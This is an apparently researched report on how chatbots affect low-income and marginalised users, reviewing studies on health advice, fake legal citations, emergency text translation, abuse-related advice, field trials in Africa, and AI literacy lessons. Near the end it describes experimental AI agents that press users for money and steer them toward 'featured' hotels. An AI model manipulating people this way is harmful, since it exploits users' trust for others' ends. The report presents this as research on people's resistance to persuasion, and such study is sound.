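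The researchers deliberately chose questions prone to misinformation, and the chatbots they tested are nearly two years old, so these figures do not mean that half of all health answers from chatbots are bad. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, where a bad answer is usually less dangerous.

Two other findings are more directly relevant to people with little education. The answers were as hard to read as texts for the later years of an American university degree. No chatbot gave a fully accurate list of references, so a reader who did try to check an answer could easily have ended up looking for a study that doesn't exist.

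### What people do with the advice

A health error does harm only if someone acts on it, and very little research tracks whether people do. In Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues' survey, 31% of ChatGPT users said they had changed their medication because of what it told them. The survey didn't establish whether the changes were good or bad. About two thirds of users also said they had turned to their doctors, so a doctor may have approved many of the changes.

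In the KFF poll, 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional, and neither did 58% of those who had asked about their mental health. Many questions don't need a doctor, and a good answer can save an unnecessary visit, so this isn't harmful in itself. But in a large share of cases, no professional had the chance to correct the answer if it was bad.

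*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of earlier research, describes a test in which ChatGPT-4.0 answered 94 open-ended questions that left out details, much as patients' questions might. Expert and non-expert judges both rated the answer correct in only 31% of cases. The test did not measure how often people received a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment, so the review treats it as evidence of misleading output, not of clinical harm.

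Barnhart and colleagues describe what they think could happen to people without access to care, and they say that much of it is anticipated. In one example, a patient who can't afford a medicine asks ChatGPT Health what happens if they miss a daily dose. If it answers that the immediate risk is low, the patient may feel free to keep skipping doses, which can be fatal in diseases such as diabetes. Even an accurate answer could do this kind of harm to someone who has no doctor to tell them about cheaper options.

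They also expect chatbots to encourage people to treat themselves. In a US survey they cite, 43.6% of respondents had taken antibiotics without a prescription, partly because of the cost of seeing a doctor and a lack of insurance or transport. But people were doing this before ChatGPT Health existed, and a chatbot could equally discourage it.

### Invented court cases

Harm is easier to document in law, because courts publish their decisions. People who can't afford a lawyer sometimes use a chatbot to draft their court papers, and the chatbot may cite earlier cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts have dealt with such material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

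*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In the United States, about 60% involved self-represented people and 40% involved lawyers at the start of June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Law360 Canada describes a separate search of Canadian decisions up to March 2026, in which self-represented people accounted for 87 of 111.

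These shares don't show that people without legal training are more easily misled than lawyers, because they don't account for how many people in each group use chatbots for court papers. Many self-represented people evidently do. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports Stanford University research that found signs of AI use in more than a third of civil lawsuits filed in two Californian counties in 2026, excluding debt-collection cases.

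Against that background, 2,334 cases worldwide is a small number. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were many cases, "all things considered". His quarterly count has fallen this year, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. Some of the latest fall may be temporary, since courts take time to rule on filings and rulings take time to reach the database.

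The count misses many errors, however. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. A fake citation goes unrecorded if neither the judge nor the other side noticed it, or if the dispute settled early. The Canadian researchers therefore call their figure a minimum. In 54 of their 111 decisions, the court mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them.

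Invented cases are also the easiest kind of legal error to catch, because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on rulings that a court had since set aside. A tenant without a lawyer would probably never notice such a mistake, and the landlord's lawyer has no reason to point out a needless concession.

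### What it costs the people who are caught

Charlotin's entries for early and mid-November 2025 include 29 decisions about self-represented people. Sixteen list no penalty and ten list a warning. One court struck out a filing and imposed a $100 penalty, and another ordered the litigant to explain themselves.

The court dismissed the remaining case, against Citibank, and barred the plaintiff from bringing the claim again. The plaintiff had admitted using an AI drafting tool and apologised, and the judge imposed no further sanctions. It is unclear from the entry whether the plaintiff lost because of the invented citations or whether the claim would have failed anyway.

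Ten of the 29 were in disputes with banks, lenders or similar finance companies. One person in Quebec, in a case against the minister responsible for social assistance, misquoted the law and relied on a rule that was no longer in force. Another, in a dispute with the lender Santander, got the court's permission to file an index verifying their citations, but the index contained more hallucinations. They knew the citations needed checking but evidently had no reliable way to do it.

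Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford analysed the database in 2025. Willison (2025) quotes her calling it a scandal that free and low-cost AI tools have "betrayed" so many people who can't afford a lawyer and harmed their cases. The database records real harm in the form of penalties, warnings and lost time. A judge who catches someone citing fake cases may also trust the rest of their argument less, which would be more serious. The database lists outcomes, so it can't show how often this happens.

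### A machine translator on an emergency line

Language models also reach people through services they didn't choose. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, studied a system in an American city of 900,000 people that translates text messages sent to the emergency number, 911. The city advertised it as working in 55 languages. Downing, a social worker who leads a team supporting immigrant and refugee victims of crime, wanted to know whether she could recommend it to her clients.

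In September 2025 Downing and Court visited the emergency call centre with two colleagues, one a native speaker of Arabic and the other of Nepali. They brought phrases from real text messages, including typing errors, slang and dialect, and both colleagues had difficulties.

The system was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that people read in newspapers but rarely use in text messages, and the dialect words and spellings they do use caused clear problems. For Nepali, it recognised only the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area are from the Bhutanese-Nepali community and almost always text in the Latin alphabet. The colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and couldn't find all the characters he needed.

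The failure came from a mismatch between formal Arabic text, which is plentiful, and the way people write to each other. It goes beyond the general weakness of language models in languages with less text, and a test in textbook Arabic would have missed it.

The dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation but usually can't read the original. The person texting sees neither the translation nor which language the system detected, and nothing tells them that a machine is translating. AI literacy wouldn't help, because they have no reason to think AI is involved. If they knew, they could at least avoid slang or make a voice call.

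A voice call is often the better choice, because the city provides human interpreters for calls and used them about 4,000 times in 2024. Call centre staff also prefer calls because they can hear distress and background noise. But one local news report suggested that people could now text instead of relying on interpreters. Court and colleagues argue that the public tends to compare machine translation with no help at all, even though the law entitles people to language assistance.

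The visit established that the system failed on realistic messages, but Court and colleagues did not count how often, and they describe no emergency in which a mistranslation hurt anyone. The risk of harm remains, and any harm would be hard to detect because the supplier had given the centre no evaluation data, nobody was monitoring whether the tool worked, and no human translator reviewed its output.

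### Advice for people whose partner is watching them

Some abusive partners use technology to control people, for instance by installing spyware on their phones, tracking their cars or taking over their accounts. Specialist clinics help victims find and remove such tools, but Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, know of only three in the United States. A victim may also be unable to visit one without the partner noticing. A chatbot is therefore an obvious alternative.

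The researchers, at New York University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, selected 193 questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora, and put them to four models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are general-purpose models. Ruth and Aimee are chatbots for people in abusive relationships. Ruth, which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends, is built on Claude, and Aimee is built on GPT. Two researchers assessed the responses.

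They judged 81% of the responses inaccurate, incomplete or ineffective, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings. In eight responses to worries about spyware, for example, GPT-4o recommended a VPN, which hides internet traffic from outsiders but doesn't remove or block a program already on the phone. In three responses about online harassment, it suggested changing passwords, which doesn't stop anyone from sending abusive messages.

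The 81% figure counts incomplete answers as well as dangerous advice, so it overstates how often the models were wrong in the ordinary sense. Several newer versions of the general-purpose models have also come out since. On the other hand, the researchers instructed the models to put the survivor's safety first, which someone typing a question in a hurry would probably not do. The models could also reply only once, whereas in a real conversation a person could ask for more if they knew something was missing.

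Prakash and colleagues then asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse whether they could put the responses into practice. Some found them "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and others said they couldn't afford the suggested steps. Some also worried that the responses ignored the danger of escalation, since an abuser who discovers that his spyware is gone may become violent.

These participants could spot the missing warning because they had lived through the abuse. Someone who has only just begun to suspect their partner may not notice that it is missing, and is probably more likely to follow the instructions straight away. The study did not test this. It measured errors and survivors' opinions of the answers, and nobody in it acted on the advice. Retaliation by an abuser remains a risk, but it would be very hard to study directly.

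## Are under-resourced users still better off with a fallible chatbot than without one?

Most audits of chatbots on health, law and voting compared their answers with expert opinion or official sources. That comparison can show whether an answer is correct, but not whether someone is better off having the chatbot. Without one, a tenant who can't get a lawyer will search the web, ask a neighbour or do nothing. A chatbot that is wrong one time in five could be much better than those options.

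The argument has two weak points. A confident wrong answer can keep someone from getting a correct one later, for instance if the tenant would otherwise have waited for the advice centre to open on Thursday. And a council that offers a chatbot may decide it no longer needs the advice centre.

### What the chatbot replaces

An invented example shows how much depends on the alternative. Each row gives what happens to 100 of one person's questions.

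| Invented figures | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Advice centre | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Chatbot, every answer accepted | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Someone who had only neighbours to ask gets 50 more right answers from the chatbot and 10 more wrong ones, so they are better off unless a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as a right one does good. Someone who uses the chatbot instead of the advice centre gets only 5 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so they are worse off unless a right answer does at least three times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

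A wrong date in a history lesson does little damage, but a wrong drug dose could easily do more harm than five good answers do good. It may be best to use both, asking the chatbot first and taking the important questions to the centre.

The Oxford medical trial made a fair comparison because its control group could use any source they liked. People with a chatbot did no better than that group. But the trial took place in the United Kingdom, where most people have cheap internet access and a free health service, so participants had much better alternatives to a chatbot than they would in a village without a clinic.

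### Teachers in Sierra Leone

About 85% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live within reach of a mobile broadband signal, but only 37% use the internet. Among users who say something limits their use, the most common reason is the cost of data. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied 469 teachers and head teachers in Sierra Leone who could use a chatbot through WhatsApp. The teachers sent it 40,350 queries over 17 months, mostly asking for facts or explanations of concepts.

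The researchers submitted a sample of these queries to the local version of Google and loaded the results as a cheap phone would. The average search result used 2,499 kilobytes of data, and the average chatbot reply used 0.8. At local prices, the data for 1,000 search results cost $2.41. In 2024, 1,000 chatbot replies cost $0.30, almost all of it for running the model. The project paid for the model, and the teachers paid almost nothing for data.

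Björkegren and colleagues recruited 25 teachers from around the world through an online survey platform. Each rated answers to ten of the queries without knowing whether they came from the chatbot or the web. They judged that 10% of the chatbot's replies contained inaccurate information, compared with 31% of the search results.

This doesn't mean that the web is three times as unreliable, because raters saw the text of only one search result at a time, picked at random from the top five, and some marked it down for not answering the question. One query about the word "effect" had produced a page about "affect". A patient searcher would compare several pages, but on a small screen with a slow connection that takes time and uses still more data. The raters may also have missed some of the chatbot's errors. The researchers confirmed at least three false statements in the 100 replies they sampled,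 including a claim that English has no two-letter words. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old, and a newer model correctly answered the three questions behind these errors.

In this case the chatbot mostly gave teachers answers they would not otherwise have looked up. Only a quarter of those surveyed used web search for teaching at least once a month, and 3.4% said they had stopped searching since they got the chatbot. Two in five had lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to use the chatbot. But the share of users who were active fell from 70% in the first month to about 25% by the seventeenth.

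Sierra Leone's teachers have low incomes, but they are not the users most at risk. In the survey, 95% said English was a main language at home. They had been trained to use the chatbot, and their work had given them practice in judging whether statements about their subject are true. Even so, some struggled in pilots to write questions the chatbot could usefully answer. The few with a bachelor's degree used it more than twice as much as the others, though the difference could be due to chance. The study did not measure whether the chatbot improved anyone's teaching or how often teachers passed its errors on to pupils.

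### Small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Kenya that measured what happened after people acted on a chatbot's advice. The 640 participants owned small businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and cybercafes. Half were randomly given a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, instructed to tailor its advice to small Kenyan firms, and the other half got business training guides. This was close to comparing the chatbot with no help, because only one of the 640 owners mentioned a guide when describing changes to their business.

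On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit, but its effects differed between weaker and stronger businesses. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made businesses that were doing worse than most before the trial perform nearly 10% worse, while those doing better than most may have gained over 15%. The loss is more certain than the gain, because in the 2024 analysis the range of plausible effects was entirely below zero for the weaker businesses but just included zero for the stronger ones.

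The researchers looked for the cause in 4,810 messages from the owners, the adviser's replies, and the owners' accounts of what they had changed. Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. A statistical model trained on the questions could not distinguish the two groups. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions and had to decide which to carry out.

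Weaker owners tended to choose generic suggestions. In the control group, 39% of weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising among their recent changes, and access to the adviser raised this by about 12 percentage points. Cutting prices reduces profit unless it brings in enough new customers. Stronger owners more often found ideas that suited their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the same researchers, gives the examples of a cybercafe owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

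The researchers conclude that stronger owners had better judgement about which advice to follow. This is plausible, but the trial did not measure judgement directly, and the analysis of the messages was exploratory. Stronger owners may also have had more money to try unusual ideas, whereas any owner can offer a discount immediately. The follow-up lasted only two months, and some advertising may have paid off later.

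"Lower your prices" was bad advice for a particular shop, and only someone who understood that shop could tell. A fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with it because it is not a false statement. Hallucination, the usual worry about chatbots, played no obvious part.

The trial is therefore evidence that a free adviser can leave people worse off than no adviser at all. Four in five owners had never used a generative AI tool, but Otis and colleagues found no sign that those who had used ChatGPT before benefited more. Results did depend on how well the business was already doing, which suggests that knowledge of the subject protected owners more than familiarity with chatbots did. The median owner was 26 and had a college degree.

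### Clinics and classrooms

Because doctors are scarce, many Kenyan patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics an LLM-based assistant that commented on their notes during consultations. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

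Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but this could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher). Expert reviewers gave the officers with the assistant better marks for diagnosis and treatment plans. They linked no serious harm to the assistant, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

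The reviewers also examined 1,000 of the system's most serious warnings to officers. They considered 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the reviewers thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Since so few of the warnings were bad, most of these mistakes must have been failures to act fully on good advice.

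These officers relied too little on the assistant. If they had followed more of its good advice, their patients might have benefited more, although recovery also depends on things outside the clinic.

Results from schools are more positive. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used a tutoring feature of the Gemini chatbot in about half their lessons over eight weeks, with two pupils sharing each device. The feature mostly replied with guiding questions and gave direct solutions in 2.1% of its messages.

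Pupils in these classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the year group to about the 60th percentile. The range of plausible effects is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google tested its own product, but an outside organisation set the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more, with the effect increasing by 0.195 for each standard deviation of prior attainment. If the relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Ghahramani (2026) acknowledges this gap on Google's behalf in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. The trial's report suggests that motivation, digital skill and reading ability may be the main barriers for weaker pupils.

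*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested six weeks of teacher-guided English tutoring in Nigeria with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Pupils who took part gained 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 in English alone.

Both school trials compared the chatbot with what pupils would have had anyway, and the chatbot did better. But a teacher chose the task and was in the room to correct mistakes, so pupils did not have to judge the chatbot's answers alone. Neither result is strong evidence about a child who asks a chatbot for help at home.

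### When a chatbot takes the place of people

The fear that services will cut human help is harder to test. In a typical trial, the clinic, school or advice centre stays open for everyone, so researchers can't detect the harm that closing it would cause.

Kim, Sim and colleagues write in *AI-Enabled Digital Literacy Support* that AI tools are gradually replacing the staff who help people with technology at American libraries, schools and community centres. They did not measure this, but interviewed 22 Maryland residents who had used such services. The interviewees liked getting instant, confidential help in many languages, but they trusted AI too much and paid little attention to its risks. All were aged 25 to 44, 20 were men, and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were hardly typical of people who need help with computers.

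The emergency text line that misread Arabic and Nepali is a more concrete example, because the alternative is a voice call with an interpreter.

The services a person would have without a chatbot depend partly on political choices. Comparing a chatbot with nothing makes sense where no service exists and none is coming, but where a government is obliged to provide one, that comparison lets a poor substitute pass as an improvement.

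### Are people in these settings more credulous?

A chatbot is riskier if its users believe every answer it gives. The best-known evidence that poorer users do so comes from India's Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs). More than a million of these women, with two to four weeks of training, visit families in their own villages to give advice on subjects such as pregnancy, contraception and vaccination.

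Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) summarise an early study by Okolo and colleagues, which found that ASHAs had low AI literacy, were fairly open to AI tools and often treated the tools' output as infallible. A later study found that ASHAs widely misread even simple charts meant to explain an AI system's diagnosis. Wadhwa and colleagues showed ASHAs health information from LLM chatbots in imagined situations. ASHAs preferred advice in the form of a story, but in ambiguous situations the stories led them to rely on the advice uncritically.

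These beliefs matter because an ASHA passes on what she learns, so one error she believes can reach many households. Sehgal and colleagues saw how this might happen when they showed 20 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan a chatbot meant only for practising difficult conversations. Several suggested playing its voice to reluctant family members or asking it for clinical information.

Okolo and colleagues' study predates LLMs, and ASHAs who have since used a chatbot may have changed their minds. All three studies included only ASHAs, so they don't show that ASHAs are more credulous than other people. Well-educated people also accept AI's mistakes, as the Americans who used ChatGPT for law-school logic problems did, while the Kenyan clinical officers tended to reject correct advice from AI.

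In *Trusting AI to increase productivity?*, Bokun and Chakraborty (2026) surveyed academics, researchers and software developers and compared the results by region. They asked how much respondents trusted generative AI and how much it helped them, and scored the answers from −2 to +2.

| Group | People | Trust | Productivity | Minutes saved per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born and working in the Global South | 3 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 10.8 |
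| Born in the Global South, working elsewhere | 11 | −0.15 | 0.22 | 12.3 |
| Born and working outside the Global South | 22 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 21.5 |

People born and working in the Global South trusted AI most but reported saving half as much time as people born and working outside it. This suggests misplaced trust, but only weakly, because the group had just three people. Given how the researchers converted answers into minutes, the group's average of 10.8 is possible only if one person chose "15–30 minutes" and the other two chose 15 minutes or less, so one different answer would have changed the average substantially.

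The 11 people who were born in the Global South but worked elsewhere trusted AI least. People born in the Global South, wherever they worked, had an average trust score of about 0.06, well below the 0.30 of those born and working outside it. Bokun and Chakraborty warn against treating the differences as robust. Professional researchers and developers are also a poor guide to how farmers or market traders use a chatbot.

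Being unable to check an answer may not make people trust it. For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans who use screen readers and AI tools that describe images, read documents aloud or identify objects. They usually couldn't verify a description because they would have needed to see the thing described. They remained sceptical, and several explained how they decided when to rely on the tools.

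Participants caught mistakes mainly through background knowledge. One noticed an error in a measurement because they already knew the subject, and the tool gave no sign of doubt. For low-stakes tasks such as drafting an email, participants were happy to use AI so they didn't have to ask friends and family for help again. For money, medicine and finding their way around, they preferred to ask a person.

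This is a sensible way to use an unreliable source, but it works only for people who have somebody to ask. Dey and colleagues also point out that people have the least basis for judging an answer when they most need to. The participants were experienced users, recruited mainly through the National Federation of the Blind, and may be more careful than most. Interviews also can't reveal errors that participants never noticed.

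The evidence suggests that trust in a chatbot depends on people's knowledge of the subject, their experience with the tool, and whether they have another source. It does not establish that marginalised or poorer people are generally more credulous.

### Where access helped and where it hurt

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials at a university, proposes that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users when its output is reliable for the task or carries expertise that weaker users lack. For example, an assistant trained on the conversations of a company's best support agents helped novices most. The paper also proposes that AI widens the gap or does harm when users have to decide for themselves what to accept. The Kenyan business owners were in that position, as were students with unrestricted access to GPT-4, who could get answers without working through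 the problems and learned less.

This fits most of the field evidence. The Sierra Leonean teachers mainly asked about basic facts, which even an old model usually got right, and the alternative was expensive. In the classrooms, teachers decided how pupils used the chatbot. The Kenyan adviser gave owners a long list of suggestions on an open-ended problem. They had nobody to help them choose, and the weaker ones lost money.

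In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more even with a teacher in charge, so good supervision may prevent harm without closing the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

Giving people some structure may help. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without an LLM. Those skilled at working with AI gained a great deal, while the less skilled gained little or even did worse. Diagrams of how the main concepts fit together made the results less unequal. The participants stood in for early-career workers, so the remedy may not carry over to people with little schooling.

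Preparing people before a consultation may help too. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* reports a trial with 2,113 people from urban and rural areas of China. Everyone was assigned a consultation, and a randomly chosen group first did e-learning through a health chatbot. That group averaged 2.95 on a measure of health awareness, against 2.34 for those who only had the consultation. The trial's main result doesn't show whether the e-learning made people healthier.

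Another approach is to give the chatbot facts that a user might not know to mention. The WhatsApp adviser in *Kissan-Dost* (2026) draws on sensors in a farmer's field and can warn that the soil is too dry for cotton and that no rain is due for five days. Such a warning is much harder to misapply than general advice about watering. Farmers largely stopped using a dashboard of the same kind of data within two weeks, but used the chatbot nearly every day during the 15 days they had it. The trial was short and always offered the chatbot last, and frequent use does not prove that harvests improved.

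Larger farming trials should provide better evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* registers a randomised trial of an adviser called Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages, which will measure harvests and household income. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* registers another in 317 villages, which began in June 2026 and runs until the end of 2027.

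## Does teaching people about AI make them harder to mislead?

The Kenyan business owners who lost money had a free AI adviser on their phones but lacked the judgement to choose well among its suggestions. One remedy is to teach people how chatbots work and how to judge their answers. This teaching can easily make people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a fair test has to include both, and few researchers have run one.

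### Four minutes of reading

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles to solve with ChatGPT's help. The puzzles came from a competition for seventh- and eighth-graders, so the maths was not beyond them. Nineteen students, chosen at random, first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong (with screenshots of real errors) and how to use it well. The other 17 read only the text's general introduction. The first group read for 4.3 minutes on average and the second for 0.9.

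For each puzzle, students saw a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o and decided whether to use it. Four answers were right, and the other four looked plausible at first but contained mistakes a careful reader could find. In one, ChatGPT gave a girl's age as 6 when the puzzle allowed only 3, 8, 12 or 14. Students who rejected an answer chose from four others, and nobody got feedback on their choices.

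| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right answer (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Share of right answers accepted minus share of wrong answers accepted | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

The fall in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, but the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = .025). The last row shows how well students told right answers from wrong ones, and those who had read about ChatGPT's weaknesses did worse.

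Taking more time did not clearly help. Students who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on the right answers rejected more of them.

Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. But Puppart and Aru point out that earlier studies used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as ChatGPT.

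### How often must a chatbot be wrong for suspicion to pay?

At face value, the Estonian text saved 7.2 points on wrong answers and lost 17.7 points on right ones. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If p is the share of its answers that are wrong, and both mistakes cost the same, the text helps only when

7.2 × p > 17.7 × (1 − p)

This holds only if the chatbot is wrong more than about 71% of the time, and at that error rate people would do better to stop using it.

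If a chatbot is instead wrong one time in ten, 100 people who read the text and each ask one question would accept about 0.7 fewer wrong answers and reject about 16 more right ones. The text would be worth reading only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true for a question about a drug dose, but it is unlikely for most everyday questions.

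The calculation favours the text in one respect, because it counts every rejected wrong answer as a success. Students who rejected a wrong answer went on to choose the right one only 22 of the 69 times. Similarly, a tenant who rejects bad advice about an eviction notice still needs to find good advice. The experiment also disadvantaged students who rejected a right answer. They could not change their minds, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options.

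The sample is far too small to support the 71% as an estimate of what AI lessons do. The group with the full text rejected 28 of 76 right answers and the other group 13 of 68, so the difference is only about 14 decisions. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, the text's true effect could plausibly be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise in over-reliance, and a rise of 2 to 33 points in under-reliance. At the most favourable ends of both ranges, the text would help overall if the chatbot was wrong more than about 8% of the time, but at the least favourable ends it would never help overall.

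Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had read the full text in under 30 seconds, which removed careless readers from one group but not the other.

Some evidence points to the same side effect outside chatbots. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues tested explainer videos about generative AI in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults and found that the videos made news less believable. That protects people from fabricated stories but also leads them to doubt some true ones.

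### Two hours with practice

A longer lesson did better in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* compares 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who took a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. The pupils first learned how LLMs work and fail. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a draft question for the chatbot, predicted whether the question would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and improved the question if necessary.

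Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question. Unknown to the pupils, half of the suggested questions left out information the chatbot needed.

Trained pupils used 51.5% of the poor questions, compared with 66.7% for the others. They also used slightly fewer of the good ones (74.4% against 79.2%), though that difference could be due to chance. The workshop reduced the use of poor questions by about 15 points and of good ones by about 5, so by the same arithmetic as before, it would do more good than harm once roughly a quarter of the questions were poor. That is a much better trade-off than the Estonian text offered, although it concerns what pupils asked, not which answers they believed.

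Trained pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. When they had used a poor question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for other pupils. Their final answers, which they wrote in their own words, scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, while other pupils' answers averaged 10.3.

The researchers could not randomise individual pupils, and the timetable decided which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less keen than those who took it. On a standard index of how well pupils told good questions from poor ones, the trained group's lead could be due to chance. The study lasted only a few days. The researchers collected no information on pupils' backgrounds, so the study can't show whether children from poorer homes gained as much.

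### Playing the part of a model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a game in which the player acts as an LLM in training. The player predicts the next word, then imitates good answers, then picks the reply that human raters would prefer. A wrong choice visibly raises the player's error score, and a short explanation follows each question. The researchers recruited 313 US adults in December 2025 and included 274 in the analysis. About half played the game, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI.

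Everyone then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a cause, and one recommended hotels while favouring certain "featured" ones. People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of going along with the agent. The plausible range is 4% to 65% lower, so the true effect could be very small.

The study did not test whether people could spot false statements, which is a different skill from resisting persuasion. The game also made people less likely to give to charity, which looks rather like under-reliance. Fan and colleagues point out that, among people who did pay, players gave more on average to the charity than non-players ($72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). This may be a sign of better judgement, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused to pay, and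 few people remain in each group.

However, players rated the hotel agent as more ethical than non-players did, even though it was steering them towards particular hotels. Knowing how a model learns may not help people much in resisting a nudge that looks like ordinary service. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups.

### Which questions to ask

The best trial with less-educated adults taught people which questions are risky to ask ChatGPT. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, recruited Australians without a university education who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. Six members of the public helped design an animation and a set of images about ChatGPT's strengths and limits. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the animation, the images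 or neither, and analysed data from 592 of them.

Participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Lower-risk questions included what a blood test measures, while higher-risk ones included what their own test result meant and whether they should see a doctor about their symptoms.

| | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
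| Intention to ask higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (out of 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |

The lesson made people warier of the risky questions but no less willing to ask the others, unlike the Estonian text, which made people warier in general. Ayre and colleagues found no sign that the lesson worked less well for people with limited health literacy, though that group had only 103 participants.

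The trial taught people what was risky and immediately afterwards measured what they said they would do, so some may simply have repeated the lesson. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't act on their intentions.

Asking a chatbot fewer risky questions is also not always good, since someone who can't reach a nurse may then get no advice at all. Across all three groups, people with limited health literacy were already less inclined to use ChatGPT for the lower-risk questions, which suggests that some of them could benefit from using it more.

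### Knowing about hallucinations and checking for them

Behaviour is harder to change than intentions. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, recorded what 19 American high-school students did on a computer before and after a 2.5-hour lesson on hallucinations. The lesson explained, among other things, that a model has no information about events after its training data ends, and that it can produce references that don't exist.

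One task was to answer questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had come to Chicago on her latest tour. After the lesson, students were much more likely to choose a suitable tool or check the answer. Their behaviour hardly changed on the other task, which was to find ten links supporting one side of a debate, perhaps partly because checking ten links is more work than looking up one fact. Li and colleagues compare the gap between knowledge and behaviour to exercise programmes, which half of participants abandon within six months.

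The students had chosen a summer course on AI, and 16 of them had already taken a computing class. If they don't check references after a lesson on invented ones, people with less time and experience probably won't either. But the study had only 19 students and no comparison group.

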